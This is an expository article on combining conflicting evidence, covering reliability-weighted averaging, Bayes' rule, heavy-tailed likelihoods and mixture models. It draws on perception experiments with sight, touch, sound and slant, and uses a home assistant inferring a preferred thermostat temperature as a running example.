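# Combining conflicting evidence: reliability-weighted averaging and causal inference, from perception to words and actions

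## Two sources of evidence about one person's goal

Cue combination is the problem of estimating something unseen from several pieces of imperfect evidence. Psychologists have studied it mainly in perception, where an observer judges an object's position from a flash and a noise, but the same problem arises when one agent tries to work out what another wants. For example, a person might tell a home assistant "I like it at 18 degrees" and then keep setting the thermostat to 23°C. The assistant has to pick a temperature for tonight. It could treat the sentence and the settings as imprecise evidence of one preference and choose a value in between. Or it could conclude that they reflect different things. The person may have stated the temperature they think a household ought to keep, but set the one that feels comfortable.

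Roughly similar gaps occur in real houses. Vine and Barnes (1989), in *Monitored indoor temperatures and reported thermostat settings*, compared the winter settings that households in the US Pacific Northwest reported in a survey with temperatures recorded inside the same houses. The reported settings were on average 2 °F (about 1.1 °C) lower than the measured temperatures, and in some households the difference was 5 °F (2.8 °C) or more. The assistant's problem is slightly different, since a reported setting describes what people do, not what they like. The building also seems to matter, because the differences were smaller in very energy-efficient homes. But the occupants' habits and attitudes also helped distinguish households with large differences from those with small ones, so the building is probably not the whole explanation.

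Perception research offers two answers to the assistant's question. One is to average the cues, giving more weight to the more reliable one. The other is to first estimate how likely the cues are to share a source, and to let each cue affect the estimate drawn from the other only to that extent. In *Perceptual Inference, Learning, and Attention in a Multisensory World*, Noppeney (2021) calls the first approach forced fusion, because an observer who follows it always merges the signals, and the second causal inference.

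Averaging cues and keeping them apart can both lead to errors. Landy, Banks and Knill, in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, describe a surface that faces the viewer squarely according to binocular disparity (the small difference between the two eyes' images) but slants 60 degrees according to its texture. If the cues are about equally reliable, their average is 30 degrees, which is far from what either cue indicates. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hunter who sees a branch move and hears a chirp. If one bird caused both, a hunter who ignores the branch loses useful information about where to aim. But if the wind moved the branch, a hunter who uses it will aim worse than one who only listened.

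### Hidden quantities, cues and noise

The hidden quantity is what the observer wants to know but cannot observe directly. For the assistant, it is the temperature the person prefers, assumed for now to be 21. A cue is one stream of evidence about the hidden quantity. In *Crossmodal associations modulate multisensory spatial integration*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2020) define a sensory cue as a signal that carries information about a characteristic of a stimulus, such as its location or identity. The assistant has two cues, a sentence that indicates 18 and a run of settings that indicates 23.

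Cues scatter around the quantity they measure. Someone who prefers 21 degrees might answer 19, 22.5, 21, 20 and 22.5 when asked on five evenings. Gaussian noise is scatter that follows a bell curve, so small errors are common, large ones are rare, and errors in either direction are equally likely. The standard deviation measures the width of the curve. If it is 1.5 degrees, about 68% of the answers will fall within 1.5 degrees of the true preference, between 19.5 and 22.5, and about 95% between 18 and 24.

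Variance is the standard deviation squared, so a standard deviation of 1.5 gives a variance of 2.25, and a standard deviation of 1 gives a variance of 1. Reliability, also called precision, is one divided by the variance, so these two cues have reliabilities of 0.44 and 1. Because of the squaring, halving a cue's standard deviation makes it four times as reliable. In *Bayesian Models of Perception and Action*, Ma, Kording and Goldreich (2022) compare the observer to a police investigator with two witnesses, one of whom was drunk at the time of the crime. A good investigator listens to both but gives more weight to the sober one.

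Reliability in this sense depends only on scatter. A person who always names a temperature exactly three degrees below the one they prefer gives a perfectly reliable but misleading cue. The simplest models exclude such cases by assuming that each cue is correct on average, as Landy and colleagues point out. The 2 °F average gap that Vine and Barnes found is the kind of steady offset these models leave out, so there is some reason to doubt the assumption when the cues are what people report and what they do.

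For the thermostat case, assume that the statement indicates 18 degrees with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the actions indicate 23 degrees with a standard deviation of 1. The statement has the larger standard deviation because people tend to round and speak from memory when they name a temperature, but can keep adjusting a thermostat until the room feels right. In a milder version of the case, the person says 22 instead of 18, and everything else stays the same.

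### From cues to beliefs: Bayes' rule

The assistant may have information about preferences before it receives either cue. A prior expresses this information as the probability of each possible value of the hidden quantity before any evidence. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two preferences are possible, 20 and 22, and that 20 is three times as common among households as 22. The prior is then 0.75 for 20 and 0.25 for 22.

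The likelihood is the probability of the observed cue, given an assumed value of the hidden quantity. The sentence "18" is off by two degrees if the person prefers 20 and by four if they prefer 22. A Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 has a height of 0.109 at two degrees from its centre and 0.0076 at four. Because temperature is continuous, these heights are probability densities, and only their ratio matters. The likelihood of a preference of 20 is therefore about 14 times that of a preference of 22.

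The posterior is the probability of each value after the evidence. Bayes' rule shows how to get it. With *s* for the hidden quantity and *x* for the cue,

p(s | x) = p(x | s) × p(s) / p(x).

The posterior probability of each candidate is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total of these products so that the posteriors add up to one. With the sentence as the only evidence, the products are 0.75 × 0.109 = 0.082 for a preference of 20 and 0.25 × 0.0076 = 0.0019 for a preference of 22. The posterior for 20 is 0.082 / 0.084, or about 98%.

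Adding the settings requires the probability of both cues together, and here the models make an assumption that does a lot of work. Two cues are conditionally independent given their source if, for any one value of the hidden quantity, the error in one cue carries no information about the error in the other. The joint likelihood is then a simple product:

p(x₁, x₂ | s) = p(x₁ | s) × p(x₂ | s).

Conditional independence is different from plain independence. Ma and colleagues use the example of ice cream sales and homicides, which rise together because both are more common on hot days. Among days of the same temperature, the link disappears. Likewise, across many households, people who name high temperatures also set high temperatures, because both depend on what they prefer. Among people who prefer exactly 21 degrees, suppose half name a number above 21 and half choose a setting above 21.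 If the two errors are independent, a quarter do both.

With that assumption the assistant can use both cues:

| Supposed preference | Prior | Likelihood of the statement (18) | Likelihood of the actions (23) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.109 | 0.0044 | 0.00036 | 44% |
| 22 | 0.25 | 0.0076 | 0.242 | 0.00046 | 56% |

The settings have turned a 98% belief in 20 into a slight lean towards 22. But the tiny products matter more than the percentages, because they show that neither candidate explains both cues well. A person who prefers 20 would hardly ever set the thermostat to 23, and a person who prefers 22 would hardly ever say 18. The percentages don't show this because the final division makes the posteriors add up to one, however badly every candidate fits. Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the hypotheses it is given, and this table has no hypothesis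 in which the sentence and the settings reflect different things.

The independence assumption can also fail. Ma and colleagues find it easier to justify for cues from two different senses than for two cues from the same sense, and they warn that slow processes, such as drifting attention, make successive measurements correlated. Both problems can arise with the thermostat. A week of flu might raise both the temperature a person asks for and the temperature they set. A setting of 23 that nobody touches for ten days is not ten separate pieces of evidence, which is a good reason to treat the whole run of settings as one cue with one standard deviation.

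### When a difference is a conflict

Two noisy cues almost never agree exactly, even when they have the same source. So, as Ma and colleagues stress, a difference between cues does not by itself show that there are two sources. But people do notice large discrepancies, as when the voices in a badly dubbed film lag behind the lips. For both models, conflict is the distance between what two cues indicate, relative to the noise expected in each.

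With independent Gaussian noise, the variances add. If the statement and the actions reflect the same preference, the difference between them has a variance of 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees. The five-degree gap between 18 and 23 is 2.8 standard deviations, and noise alone would produce a gap at least that wide about once in 180 cases. In the mild version, the gap between 22 and 23 is only 0.55 standard deviations. Noise alone would produce a gap at least that wide 58% of the time, so it is no reason to think the statement and the actions reflect different preferences.

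The same five-degree gap would mean much less if the cues were less reliable. If both standard deviations were tripled, to 4.5 and 3 degrees, the gap would be only 0.9 standard deviations of the difference, which is unremarkable. An assistant that reacted to any gap over, say, three degrees would therefore be too suspicious when people speak loosely and not suspicious enough when they choose their words carefully.

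Even a gap that noise produces only once in 180 cases does not settle whether there are two sources. Separate sources might rarely produce such a gap either, or they might be so uncommon that a rare error is still the better explanation. The assistant has to weigh these possibilities to get the probability that there is one source, which is labeled the common-source posterior in later calculations.

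### Why perception is the place to start

In a perception experiment, the researcher knows an object's true position because they put it there, and they can vary the noise in a cue and the gap between two cues independently. But nobody can look up the temperature a person really prefers, and the assistant isn't given a standard deviation for what the person says about it.

Ernst and Banks (2002) did this with sight and touch. Their participants looked at a raised ridge on a three-dimensional display while feeling a simulated ridge between finger and thumb, and judged which of two ridges was taller. The experimenters made sight less reliable by randomly shifting the image's dots in depth, at four noise levels from 0 to 200%. They also made the seen and felt heights differ by 0, 3 or 6 mm around an average of 55 mm. They measured each sense's noise separately by testing it alone.

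Those measurements let us put the gaps on the previous section's scale. The smallest height difference that participants could reliably detect was about 8.5% of the ridge's height by touch. By sight, it was 4% with a clean image and 20% with the noisiest one. At these thresholds, a 6 mm gap is about 1.6 standard deviations of the expected difference with the clean image and about 0.7 with the noisiest. So the experiment tested only modest conflicts, closer to the mild thermostat case than to the full one. Ernst and Banks noted that with larger gaps, people might have discounted one of the senses.

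More recent experiments also control whether there is one source or two. Liu and colleagues played sounds from seven hidden loudspeakers, placed up to 15 degrees to either side of straight ahead, and showed a spot of light whose width set its reliability at one of three levels. On half of the trials with both signals, the light appeared where the sound was; on the rest, its position was random. Each of the 15 participants completed 3,000 trials, sometimes pointing to the light or the sound and sometimes judging whether the two shared a location. The researchers could check each judgement about sources against the truth, which is impossible with a record of somebody's thermostat settings.

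Experimenters don't fully control the cues people receive. Landy and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judged the depth of ridges on a computer screen and then of real ridges made from textured card. Disparity influenced judgements of the real ridges much more, probably because everything on a flat screen is in focus at the same distance, an unintended cue that makes the ridges look flatter. The noise can also differ from what the usual models assume. Liu and colleagues found that it was lowest straight ahead, grew towards the sides and then levelled off, whereas those models treat it as constant. They could detect this only because they had hundreds of trials per person with a known right answer. The assistant's values of 1.5 and 1 are not based on such trials, and the five-degree gap is a large conflict only if those values are about right.

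## Weighting each cue by its reliability

If the assistant's two standard deviations are right, and the sentence and the settings reflect a single preference, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average in which each cue counts in proportion to its reliability. The earlier calculation allowed only two preferences, 20 and 22. This one allows every temperature and uses a flat prior, meaning the assistant initially treats them all as equally probable. The posterior is then proportional to the product of the two likelihoods, so we derive the average by multiplying two bell curves.

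### Multiplying two likelihoods

For a supposed preference *s*, the likelihood of a cue *x* with variance σ² is proportional to exp(−(x − s)² / 2σ²). Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the joint likelihood of both cues is proportional to

exp(−½ [r₁(x₁ − s)² + r₂(x₂ − s)²]),

where r₁ = 1/σ₁² and r₂ = 1/σ₂² are the reliabilities. Each term in the bracket is a parabola in *s*, and two parabolas add up to another parabola. Completing the square gives

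r₁(x₁ − s)² + r₂(x₂ − s)² = (r₁ + r₂)(s − ŝ)² + (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

with ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, w₁ = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂) and w₂ = r₂ / (r₁ + r₂).

Only the term with (s − ŝ)² depends on the preference, s. It describes a bell curve with its peak at ŝ and a reliability of r₁ + r₂. So the best estimate is an average in which each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability. The combined variance, 1 / (r₁ + r₂), is smaller than the variance of either cue alone.

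In the thermostat case, the reliabilities are 0.44 for the statement and 1 for the actions, for a total of 1.44. The weights are therefore 0.31 and 0.69, and the estimate is 0.31 × 18 + 0.69 × 23, or about 21.5 degrees. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1 / 1.44, which is 0.83. In the mild version, where the person says 22, the same weights give an estimate of 22.7 degrees with the same standard deviation.

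A Gaussian prior is easy to add because it acts as a third cue. If households' preferences centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, the prior would have a reliability of 0.25 and would lower the estimate from 21.5 to 21.2. Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004), in *Slant from texture and disparity cues*, left the prior out of their calculations because it was much broader than their cues, and most work on the subject does the same.

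Among all weighted averages that are correct on average, the reliability-weighted one has the lowest variance, and if the noise is Gaussian, no more complicated rule does better. But the advantage is often small. An assistant that gave the statement and the actions equal weight would have a standard deviation of 0.90, and one that ignored the statement would have a standard deviation of 1. Meijer and Noppeney point out in *Computational models of multisensory integration* that the gain is largest when the cues are equally reliable. The variance is then half that of either cue alone, so the standard deviation is lower by a factor of √2, or about 29%. The theory is hard to test because experimenters have to detect improvements of that size or less in people's noisy judgements.

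### The gap between the cues drops out

The distance between the cues appears in the derivation only in the leftover term (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). Because that term doesn't contain *s*, it scales the likelihood of every candidate temperature by the same factor, which cancels in the final division in Bayes' rule.

| Case | Statement | Actions | Gap in standard deviations | Factor removed by the division | Estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
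|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 22 | 23 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 22.7 | 0.83 |
| Full | 18 | 23 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 21.5 | 0.83 |

Even under the best single temperature, the cues are about 40 times less likely in the full case than in the mild one. Yet the assistant uses the same weights and ends up equally certain. With 18 and 23, it is 95% sure that the preference lies between 19.8 and 23.1. If the person said 10 and set 30, it would estimate 23.8, still with a standard deviation of 0.83.

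This certainty is correct if the cues share one source, as forced fusion assumes. Under that assumption, a wide gap between the cues can only be due to chance, and it doesn't change how noisy they are. But as with the two-candidate table earlier, the answer doesn't show that the assumption has become implausible.

The stated certainty also depends on the two assumptions from the previous section, that each cue is correct on average and that the errors are independent. For the person who always names a temperature three degrees too low, "18" means 21, so the right average is 22.4 and the assistant's 21.5 is 0.9 degrees too low. Collecting more statements of the same kind would increase the error, because the biased cue would seem more reliable and get more weight.

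Landy and colleagues describe the same problem in perception. Suppose a person's new spectacles add 20 degrees to the slant they see, while touch is accurate and equally reliable. A surface that faces them squarely then seems slanted by 20 degrees when they look at it, 0 when they feel it and 10 when they do both. People do adapt to such distortions. Adams, Banks and van Ee had people wear a magnifying lens over one eye for six days. At first, surfaces viewed with both eyes looked slanted by about 10 degrees, but by the end they looked normal again. This shows that people can bring cues into agreement, but not that the cues are then accurate. Likewise, an assistant with a long record could discover that a person's statements run three degrees below their settings, but it couldn't tell from the record alone which of the two was off.

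Correlated errors mostly affect the certainty of the combined estimate. If the errors in the statement and the actions had a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average would have weights of 0.14 and 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so the statement would add almost nothing. An assistant that wrongly assumed independence would keep its weights of 0.31 and 0.69 and report a standard deviation of 0.83, when the true figure was 1.01. Its estimate would be slightly less reliable than one based on the actions alone, although it would report a more reliable one.

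### Tests with sight, touch and sound

According to Landy and colleagues, the model's two main predictions are that people weight each cue in proportion to its reliability, and that the reliability of their combined judgement equals the sum of the reliabilities of their single-cue judgements. Both predictions are unusually strict, because researchers can calculate them from single-cue trials before they look at any trial with two cues.

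Ernst and Banks first measured how well their four participants judged a ridge's height by sight alone and by touch alone. In the combined trials, participants compared a ridge whose seen and felt heights differed with one whose heights agreed. The height at which the two ridges seemed equal showed how far the judgement had moved towards sight or touch, and therefore the weight of each. The single-sense thresholds imply that sight should have a weight of about 0.82 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest. A ridge that looked 58 mm tall and felt 52 mm tall should then seem 56.9 mm tall with the clean image and 52.9 mm tall with the noisiest.

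The measured weight given to vision fell as visual noise increased, much as predicted, and participants' thresholds with both senses were also close to the predicted ones. Because the noise level changed at random from trial to trial, the weights must have adjusted within the one second that each ridge was present. Ernst and Banks used the result to explain an older finding called visual capture. In an earlier experiment, people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look rectangular, and their perception of its shape depended almost entirely on vision. Weighting by reliability predicts this whenever sight is much more precise than touch, though researchers had treated it as a special power of sight.

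Alais and Burr (2004), in *The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration*, made the same argument about sight and hearing. In the ventriloquist effect, a voice seems to come from the puppet's moving mouth. If this happens because people usually locate things better by eye than by ear, blurring the image enough should reverse it. Alais and Burr paired clicks with brief blobs of light of different widths, and asked participants which of two such pairs was further left. One participant could locate the clicks to within about 6 degrees, the smallest blob to within 1 degree and the largest to within about 20. These figures imply a weight for vision of about 0.97 with the smallest blob and 0.08 with the largest. Participants' judgements followed the light when it was sharp, followed the click when the light was very blurred, and lay between the two for medium blobs.

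To show that people average, an experiment must test whether two cues make them more precise, as well as measuring the weights. Someone who relied on one sense at random in each trial, choosing the light more often when it was sharp, would produce the same average position as someone who averaged, but their judgements would scatter more. Alais and Burr tested precision in six participants, using the blob that each could locate about as well as the click, because the gain should be largest when the cues are about equally reliable. Thresholds with both cues were lower than the average single-cue threshold by a factor of 1.425, compared with a predicted 1.414.

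The match is less impressive for individuals. All six did better with both cues than with their better single cue, and the improvement was statistically significant for the group. But Alais and Burr count the improvement as significant for only two of the six individually, and only one of the p-values they list is below 0.05. They suggest that the cause could be measurement error, correlated noise in the two senses, or noise added after the cues are combined.

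### Tests with two cues to slant

In these experiments the researchers made a cue unreliable by adding noise or blur, which might draw attention to the bad cue. Experiments on surface slant avoid this problem because the reliability of the cues changes with the slant itself. Texture is a poor cue to slant when the surface faces the viewer and a good one when it is steep. Knill and Saunders (2003), in *Do humans optimally integrate stereo and texture information*, tested seven students at slants from 0 to 70 degrees. All seven gave texture more weight at steeper slants. The students also differed in how well they could use binocular disparity, and at each slant these differences helped predict who relied more on texture. On average, they gave texture 0.12 less weight than the theory predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

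Hillis and colleagues also varied viewing distance, since disparity gets less reliable as a surface moves away but texture doesn't. Their four observers, two of whom knew the hypotheses, judged surfaces at 19, 57 and 172 cm. The weight of disparity fell as distance and slant increased, and the observers' thresholds mostly matched the predictions. There were three exceptions. One observer gave disparity too little weight for steep surfaces at the nearest distance, where he saw double. Another was more precise with both cues than predicted, probably because the disparity-only test had underestimated her precision. Two observers gave disparity too much weight at the furthest distance, where they had trouble merging the two eyes' images in the disparity-only test. These explanations are plausible, but Hillis and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

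All of these experiments used small conflicts. Researchers need some conflict to measure the weights, but too much would reveal to participants that the cues don't belong together. None of Ernst and Banks's participants had noticed any mismatch when asked afterwards. Hillis and colleagues kept their conflicts to 10 degrees or less, which people generally can't detect, and Knill and Saunders aimed for conflicts of half a threshold and one threshold. Alais and Burr placed the light and the click up to 10 degrees apart, but they also asked participants to imagine a single event, like a ball hitting the screen, which in effect told them to assume a common source.

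So the experiments are good evidence about how people combine cues when they have no reason to doubt that the cues belong together, but weak evidence about what people would do with a gap as wide as the one between 18 and 23. Landy and colleagues cite other work in which people stopped combining lights and sounds that were far apart, which forced fusion can't explain.

### What is lost when cues are fused

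Even when averaging works as intended, it loses the separate cues. If the assistant stores only "21.5, with a standard deviation of 0.83", it can't later tell whether the person said 18 and set 23 or was consistent. Adults can also lose access to the separate cues from their own senses.

In *Fusion of visual cues is not mandatory in children*, Nardini, Bedford and Mareschal (2010) asked 20 adults and 20 six-year-olds whether two discs had the same slant. One disc was always slanted by 45 degrees. In the critical condition, the other disc's texture indicated a slant steeper than 45 degrees, and its disparity indicated a slant that was shallower by the same amount. Averaging these cues gives a slant close to 45 degrees, so people who average them will wrongly conclude that the discs match, while people who can use either cue separately will see a difference.

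Adults did worse in this condition than with either cue alone. They retained a little access to the separate cues, but their performance was close to what complete fusion predicts. The six-year-olds outperformed the adults. Their performance fell between their results for the two single cues, so they could still detect the difference despite the conflict. However, the researchers gave the children differences of 25 degrees and the adults 12.5, to make the single-cue tasks equally hard for both groups. The children were therefore better relative to their own ability with one cue, and the experiment doesn't show that they are better at detecting conflict in general.

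This put the children at a disadvantage when the cues agreed. In a separate experiment with participants aged six to adult, only the 12-year-olds and adults judged slant more precisely with both cues than with the better cue alone. Six-year-olds gave texture more weight in the condition where it was less reliable. But on the hardest trials of a third experiment, six-year-olds, unlike adults, answered faster with two cues than with one, as if they had used whichever cue became available first.

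Nardini and colleagues suggest that keeping cues separate helps children learn, because noticing a conflict lets them detect that one sense needs correcting while the body is still growing. Their experiments fit this idea but don't test it. Alais and Burr (2019) similarly say that the senses can't usefully be combined until they have been calibrated against each other. They maintain that weighted averaging is an excellent model of what people do after this calibration.

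The trade-off seems relevant to the assistant, though it can both calculate the average for tonight's temperature and keep the statement and the settings on record. With that record, it could notice a steady offset between the two or reconsider whether they had one source.

### The dispute over optimal weighting

An assistant could use the weighted average even if no human did, because the derivation is about noise, not human psychology. The evidence on whether people weight cues optimally is mixed.

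In some experiments, the weights people gave to cues didn't match the cues' reliability. Landy and colleagues list three, one by Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin and two by Rosas, Wichmann, Wagemans and co-authors. In the Battaglia experiment, people located things by sight and sound and relied on vision more than its reliability justified. Alais and Burr object that the conflict between sight and sound always went in the same direction, so participants might have recalibrated one sense to the other during the experiment. The Battaglia study also didn't report how precise people were with both cues, which Alais and Burr consider the stricter test. But they say they can't be sure which difference between the studies mattered. Their own participants had extensive practice with the sounds, and people without it might give sound too little weight.

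Researchers also disagree about what a failed prediction means. Landy and colleagues assume that people are close to optimal in tasks that mattered for survival, and treat apparent failures as a sign that researchers may have misdescribed the task. This approach has been productive. For example, researchers can check for noise that enters after the cues are combined, which would make their predicted weights too equal. But the approach also makes the theory hard to refute, because some unmeasured noise or extra cue could nearly always explain a bad result.

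A more basic objection is that a different rule could produce the same data. In *The case against probabilistic inference*, Domini (2022) argues that the visual system doesn't estimate reliability when it judges depth. In his theory, each cue gives a steady but usually too shallow impression of depth, equal to the true depth times the cue's strength, *k*. Two cues with strengths k₁ and k₂ have a combined strength of √(k₁² + k₂²).

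This vector sum rule makes the same prediction about precision as weighted averaging. In Domini's account, people fail to distinguish two depths because of limits such as imperfect memory, which add the same amount of noise whatever the cue. A stronger cue spreads the depths further apart in perception, so the smallest detectable difference, *T*, is proportional to 1/k. Since the squares of the strengths add,

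1/T² = 1/T₁² + 1/T₂²,

which is exactly what one gets by adding reliabilities. The improved thresholds in the slant experiments therefore don't settle which rule is right.

The rules do differ in how deep they predict a surface will look. Suppose a bump is 10 cm deep, but looks 8 cm deep from texture alone and 6 cm deep from shading alone. A weighted average of the two must lie between 6 and 8 cm, whereas the vector sum is 10 cm. Domini shows pictures of one surface in which texture and shading together seem to give more depth than either alone.

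Landy and colleagues had already proposed that an older result of this kind arose from the uniform focus of screen images, which makes them look flatter. If texture and shading each indicate a depth of 10 cm, focus indicates 0, and all three cues are equally reliable, then texture and focus average to 5 cm. Adding shading raises the average to 6.7 cm, so the surface looks deeper even though the observer is only averaging.

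The same reply could be made about Domini's pictures, which are also flat. He also reports a conventional cue-combination experiment that is harder to dismiss, with results that fit the vector sum and contradict the weighted average. For depth, the founding experiments probably show that people gain precision from a second cue, but not that they do so by tracking reliability. His argument applies less directly to Alais and Burr's lights and clicks, because his theory is about three-dimensional vision and their participants judged left-right position.

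## Allowing for outliers when cues disagree strongly

The weighted average can be a poor answer when the cues are far apart. Suppose the person with the thermostat says "14 degrees" instead of 18, and still sets it to 23. The average is then 20.2 degrees, and its standard deviation is still 0.83. Measured in each cue's own standard deviation, the average is about four away from what the person said and almost three from what they did, so neither cue supports it. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, consider this kind of compromise unrealistic because it conflicts with the sources it combines.

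The simplest fix still assumes that both cues reflect one preference, but allows either to be badly wrong occasionally. The person might have misspoken, or a guest might have changed the thermostat. This means replacing the Gaussian likelihood with a heavy-tailed one, which gives large errors a small but non-negligible probability.

### From thin tails to heavy tails

Gaussian likelihoods force a compromise between cues because their tails are thin. The log of a Gaussian likelihood is a parabola with slope r(x − s), which measures how strongly the cue shifts the estimate. A cue's influence therefore grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, and the influences of two distant cues balance only at a point between them.

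The usual heavy-tailed alternative is Student's t distribution, a bell curve with a parameter called the degrees of freedom. The lower this number, the heavier the tails. With three degrees of freedom, the likelihood is proportional to

[1 + (x − s)² / 3σ²]⁻².

Here σ is a scale that sets the width of the middle of the curve, and the assistant can keep its values of 1.5 and 1. These are no longer standard deviations, which are √3 times larger because of the tails. Large errors are much less improbable under the Student-t than under the Gaussian. If the person prefers 18 degrees, settings of 23 are off by five times the scale. The Gaussian likelihood of such an error is about 270,000 times lower than that of no error, while the Student-t likelihood is only 87 times lower.

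The slope of the logarithm is now

4(x − s) / (3σ² + (x − s)²),

which rises at first but falls once the distance exceeds √3 times the scale. That happens at 2.6 degrees for the statement and 1.7 for the actions. Beyond that point, the further a cue is from the estimate, the less it influences it.

Multiplying the two likelihoods, with a flat prior, gives these results:

| Statement | Actions | Gaussian estimate | Student-t: most probable value | Student-t: mean | Student-t: standard deviation |
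|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 23 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.6 | 0.98 |
| 18 | 23 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 23 | 20.2 | 22.7, with a lower peak at 14.9 | 20.3 | 3.4 |

When the cues nearly agree, the two models give almost the same estimate. When the cues are 18 and 23, the Student-t posterior has a single peak at 22.4 and a long shoulder towards 18. When they are 14 and 23, it has two peaks, at 14.9 and 22.7. The peak at 22.7 is about four times as high as the other, and about 75% of the probability lies on its side of the dip between them.

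But the means are close to the Gaussian estimates, so heavy tails barely change the temperature the assistant chooses if it uses the mean. They mainly make it less certain, which is still an improvement, because the Gaussian standard deviation stays at 0.83 however far apart the cues are. To get an estimate that one cue clearly supports, the assistant has to choose the highest peak instead. Which is better depends on how bad different mistakes are. The mean minimises the expected squared error, so 20.3 is a reasonable hedge if one large error is much worse than several small ones, although the person probably doesn't prefer that temperature.

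### Large conflicts in slant perception

Landy, Maloney and Young designed experiments to test whether people become robust in this sense as depth cues grow more inconsistent, but their first data, on texture and motion, fitted a weighted average. Girshick and Banks (2009), in *Probabilistic combination of slant information*, later found clear evidence of robustness. They varied the conflict between the slants indicated by binocular disparity and texture. People averaged the two cues when the conflict was small, but one cue alone determined the slant they saw when it was large.

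Girshick and Banks report that the rejected cue was sometimes disparity and sometimes texture, and wasn't necessarily the more variable one. A later study of the visual cortex, *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, instead describes their result as a return to the more reliable cue as conflict increases. Girshick and Banks show that likelihoods with heavier tails than a Gaussian predict both the averaging and the rejection. They also found that their observers, like the adults in Nardini's experiment, had lost conscious access to the slant indicated by each cue, even though the slant they saw matched one of them.

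In *Robust cue integration*, Knill (2007) got a different result with disparity and the shape of a figure. People tend to see an ellipse as a slanted circle, so the narrower it is, the more slanted it looks. In each of two experiments, eight students adjusted a line until it seemed perpendicular to the surface of an ellipse filled with random dots. Disparity always indicated a slant of 35 degrees in one experiment and 55 degrees in the other, while Knill varied the ellipse's true shape. For example, if an ellipse is 0.6 times as tall as it is wide and slants by 35 degrees, it has the same image as a circle slanted by 60.6 degrees, so the two cues conflict by 25.6 degrees.

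The students gave shape the most weight when the figure was nearly circular. This weight fell smoothly as the conflict grew, but it levelled off above zero when shape indicated a much steeper slant than disparity did. For the ellipse in the example, the weight was 0.15, so the surface looked slanted by about 39 degrees.

Ordinary reliability weighting doesn't explain this. An ellipse with an aspect ratio of 0.9 in the 55-degree experiment had nearly the same shape in the image as the 0.6 ellipse in the 35-degree experiment, so people should have measured both shapes about equally well. Disparity is more reliable at 55 degrees, so shape should have had less weight there. Instead, shape had a weight of 0.41 at 55 degrees and 0.15 at 35 degrees.

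### A mixture of good and bad cues

Knill's explanation is that people have a mixed prior about shape, assuming that most ellipses in images come from circles but a few come from figures of other shapes. The ellipse's shape is a precise cue to slant if the figure is a circle and a vague one if it isn't. The full likelihood is the sum of a tall, narrow curve for circles and a low, broad one for other figures, each multiplied by the probability of that kind of figure. When disparity indicates roughly the slant a circle would have, the narrow curve has the most influence. When disparity indicates a very different slant, the narrow curve is almost zero there, so only the broad one has much influence.

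The same model works for the thermostat. Suppose that people state their preference carefully 90% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and carelessly 10% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5. The actions keep their Gaussian noise. If a person says 22 and sets 23, the probability that they spoke carelessly is only 4%. The statement has a weight of 0.30, almost the same as before, and the mean estimate is 22.7. If they say 18 and still set 23, the probability of carelessness is 53%, the weight is 0.16 and the mean is 22.2. If they say 14, carelessness is almost certain and the weight falls to 0.04, so even the mean moves back towards the actions, to 22.7.

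The careless hypothesis doesn't always do best, even though it can accommodate any gap. Knill explains why in an earlier paper, *Mixture models and the probabilistic structure of depth cues* (2003). A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible observations, so it makes any particular one less probable. In the thermostat case, a gap of one degree is about 2.5 times as probable if the person spoke carefully as if they spoke carelessly.

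The model fitted Knill's data well, but the fit alone is not strong evidence, since he adjusted four parameters to match ten average weights in each experiment. The fitted noise in people's measurements of shape is more persuasive, because it fell within the range that other researchers had found. The fitted share of non-circular figures is less persuasive, because it was 12% in one experiment and 4% in the other, although people should have used the same prior in both. Knill attributes the difference to his approximate values for the noise in disparity, which he took from earlier threshold experiments. Todd, Christensen and Guckes argue in *Are discrimination thresholds a valid measure of variance for judgments of slant* that such thresholds depend on more than the variance of people's slant judgements.

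### Why the two results differ

In Knill's model, only shape has a heavy-tailed likelihood, so only shape can lose influence. Girshick and Banks found that disparity could also lose influence, which suggests that both cues have heavy tails. Heavy tails for disparity are plausible because, as Knill points out, the brain sometimes matches the wrong features in the two eyes' images, which would produce large errors in disparity. He adds that an image that looks exactly like a square grid in perspective is very unlikely to show an irregular pattern, so an observer might sensibly doubt disparity rather than shape.

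The results also differ in whether the discounted cue kept any weight. The non-circular figures in Knill's fitted prior are fairly close to circles, so their shape remains slightly informative. If people expected non-circular figures to have almost any shape, the weight on shape would fall to nearly zero.

How people turn a posterior into a judgement may also matter. Someone who reports the mean will shift gradually from one interpretation to the other, while someone who first decides whether the figure is a circle, and then ignores the alternative, will seem to reject a cue outright. Averaging over many such decisions could make the change look gradual, but Knill notes that the average weight should then keep falling towards zero, and in his data it levelled off. It therefore seems more likely that different cues have different kinds of error.

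### Seeing one slant, then the other

If the posterior has two peaks, people might alternate between two interpretations. Wismeijer, Erkelens and colleagues (2010), in *Depth cue combination in spontaneous eye movements*, cite an earlier experiment in which people's perception of a surface did alternate between the slants indicated by two cues.

In their own study, six people looked at planes in which perspective and disparity indicated different directions of slope. With conflicts of up to 45 degrees, the judgements clustered between the directions the two cues indicated. With conflicts of 90 or 180 degrees, the pooled judgements had two peaks, mostly because some people followed perspective and others followed disparity, and only occasionally because the same person did both. Two peaks in pooled data are therefore weak evidence that anyone's perception switches. Knill (2003) argues that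 a scene usually has enough information to settle which interpretation is right, because bistable perception is rare in everyday life.

### When a distant source loses all influence

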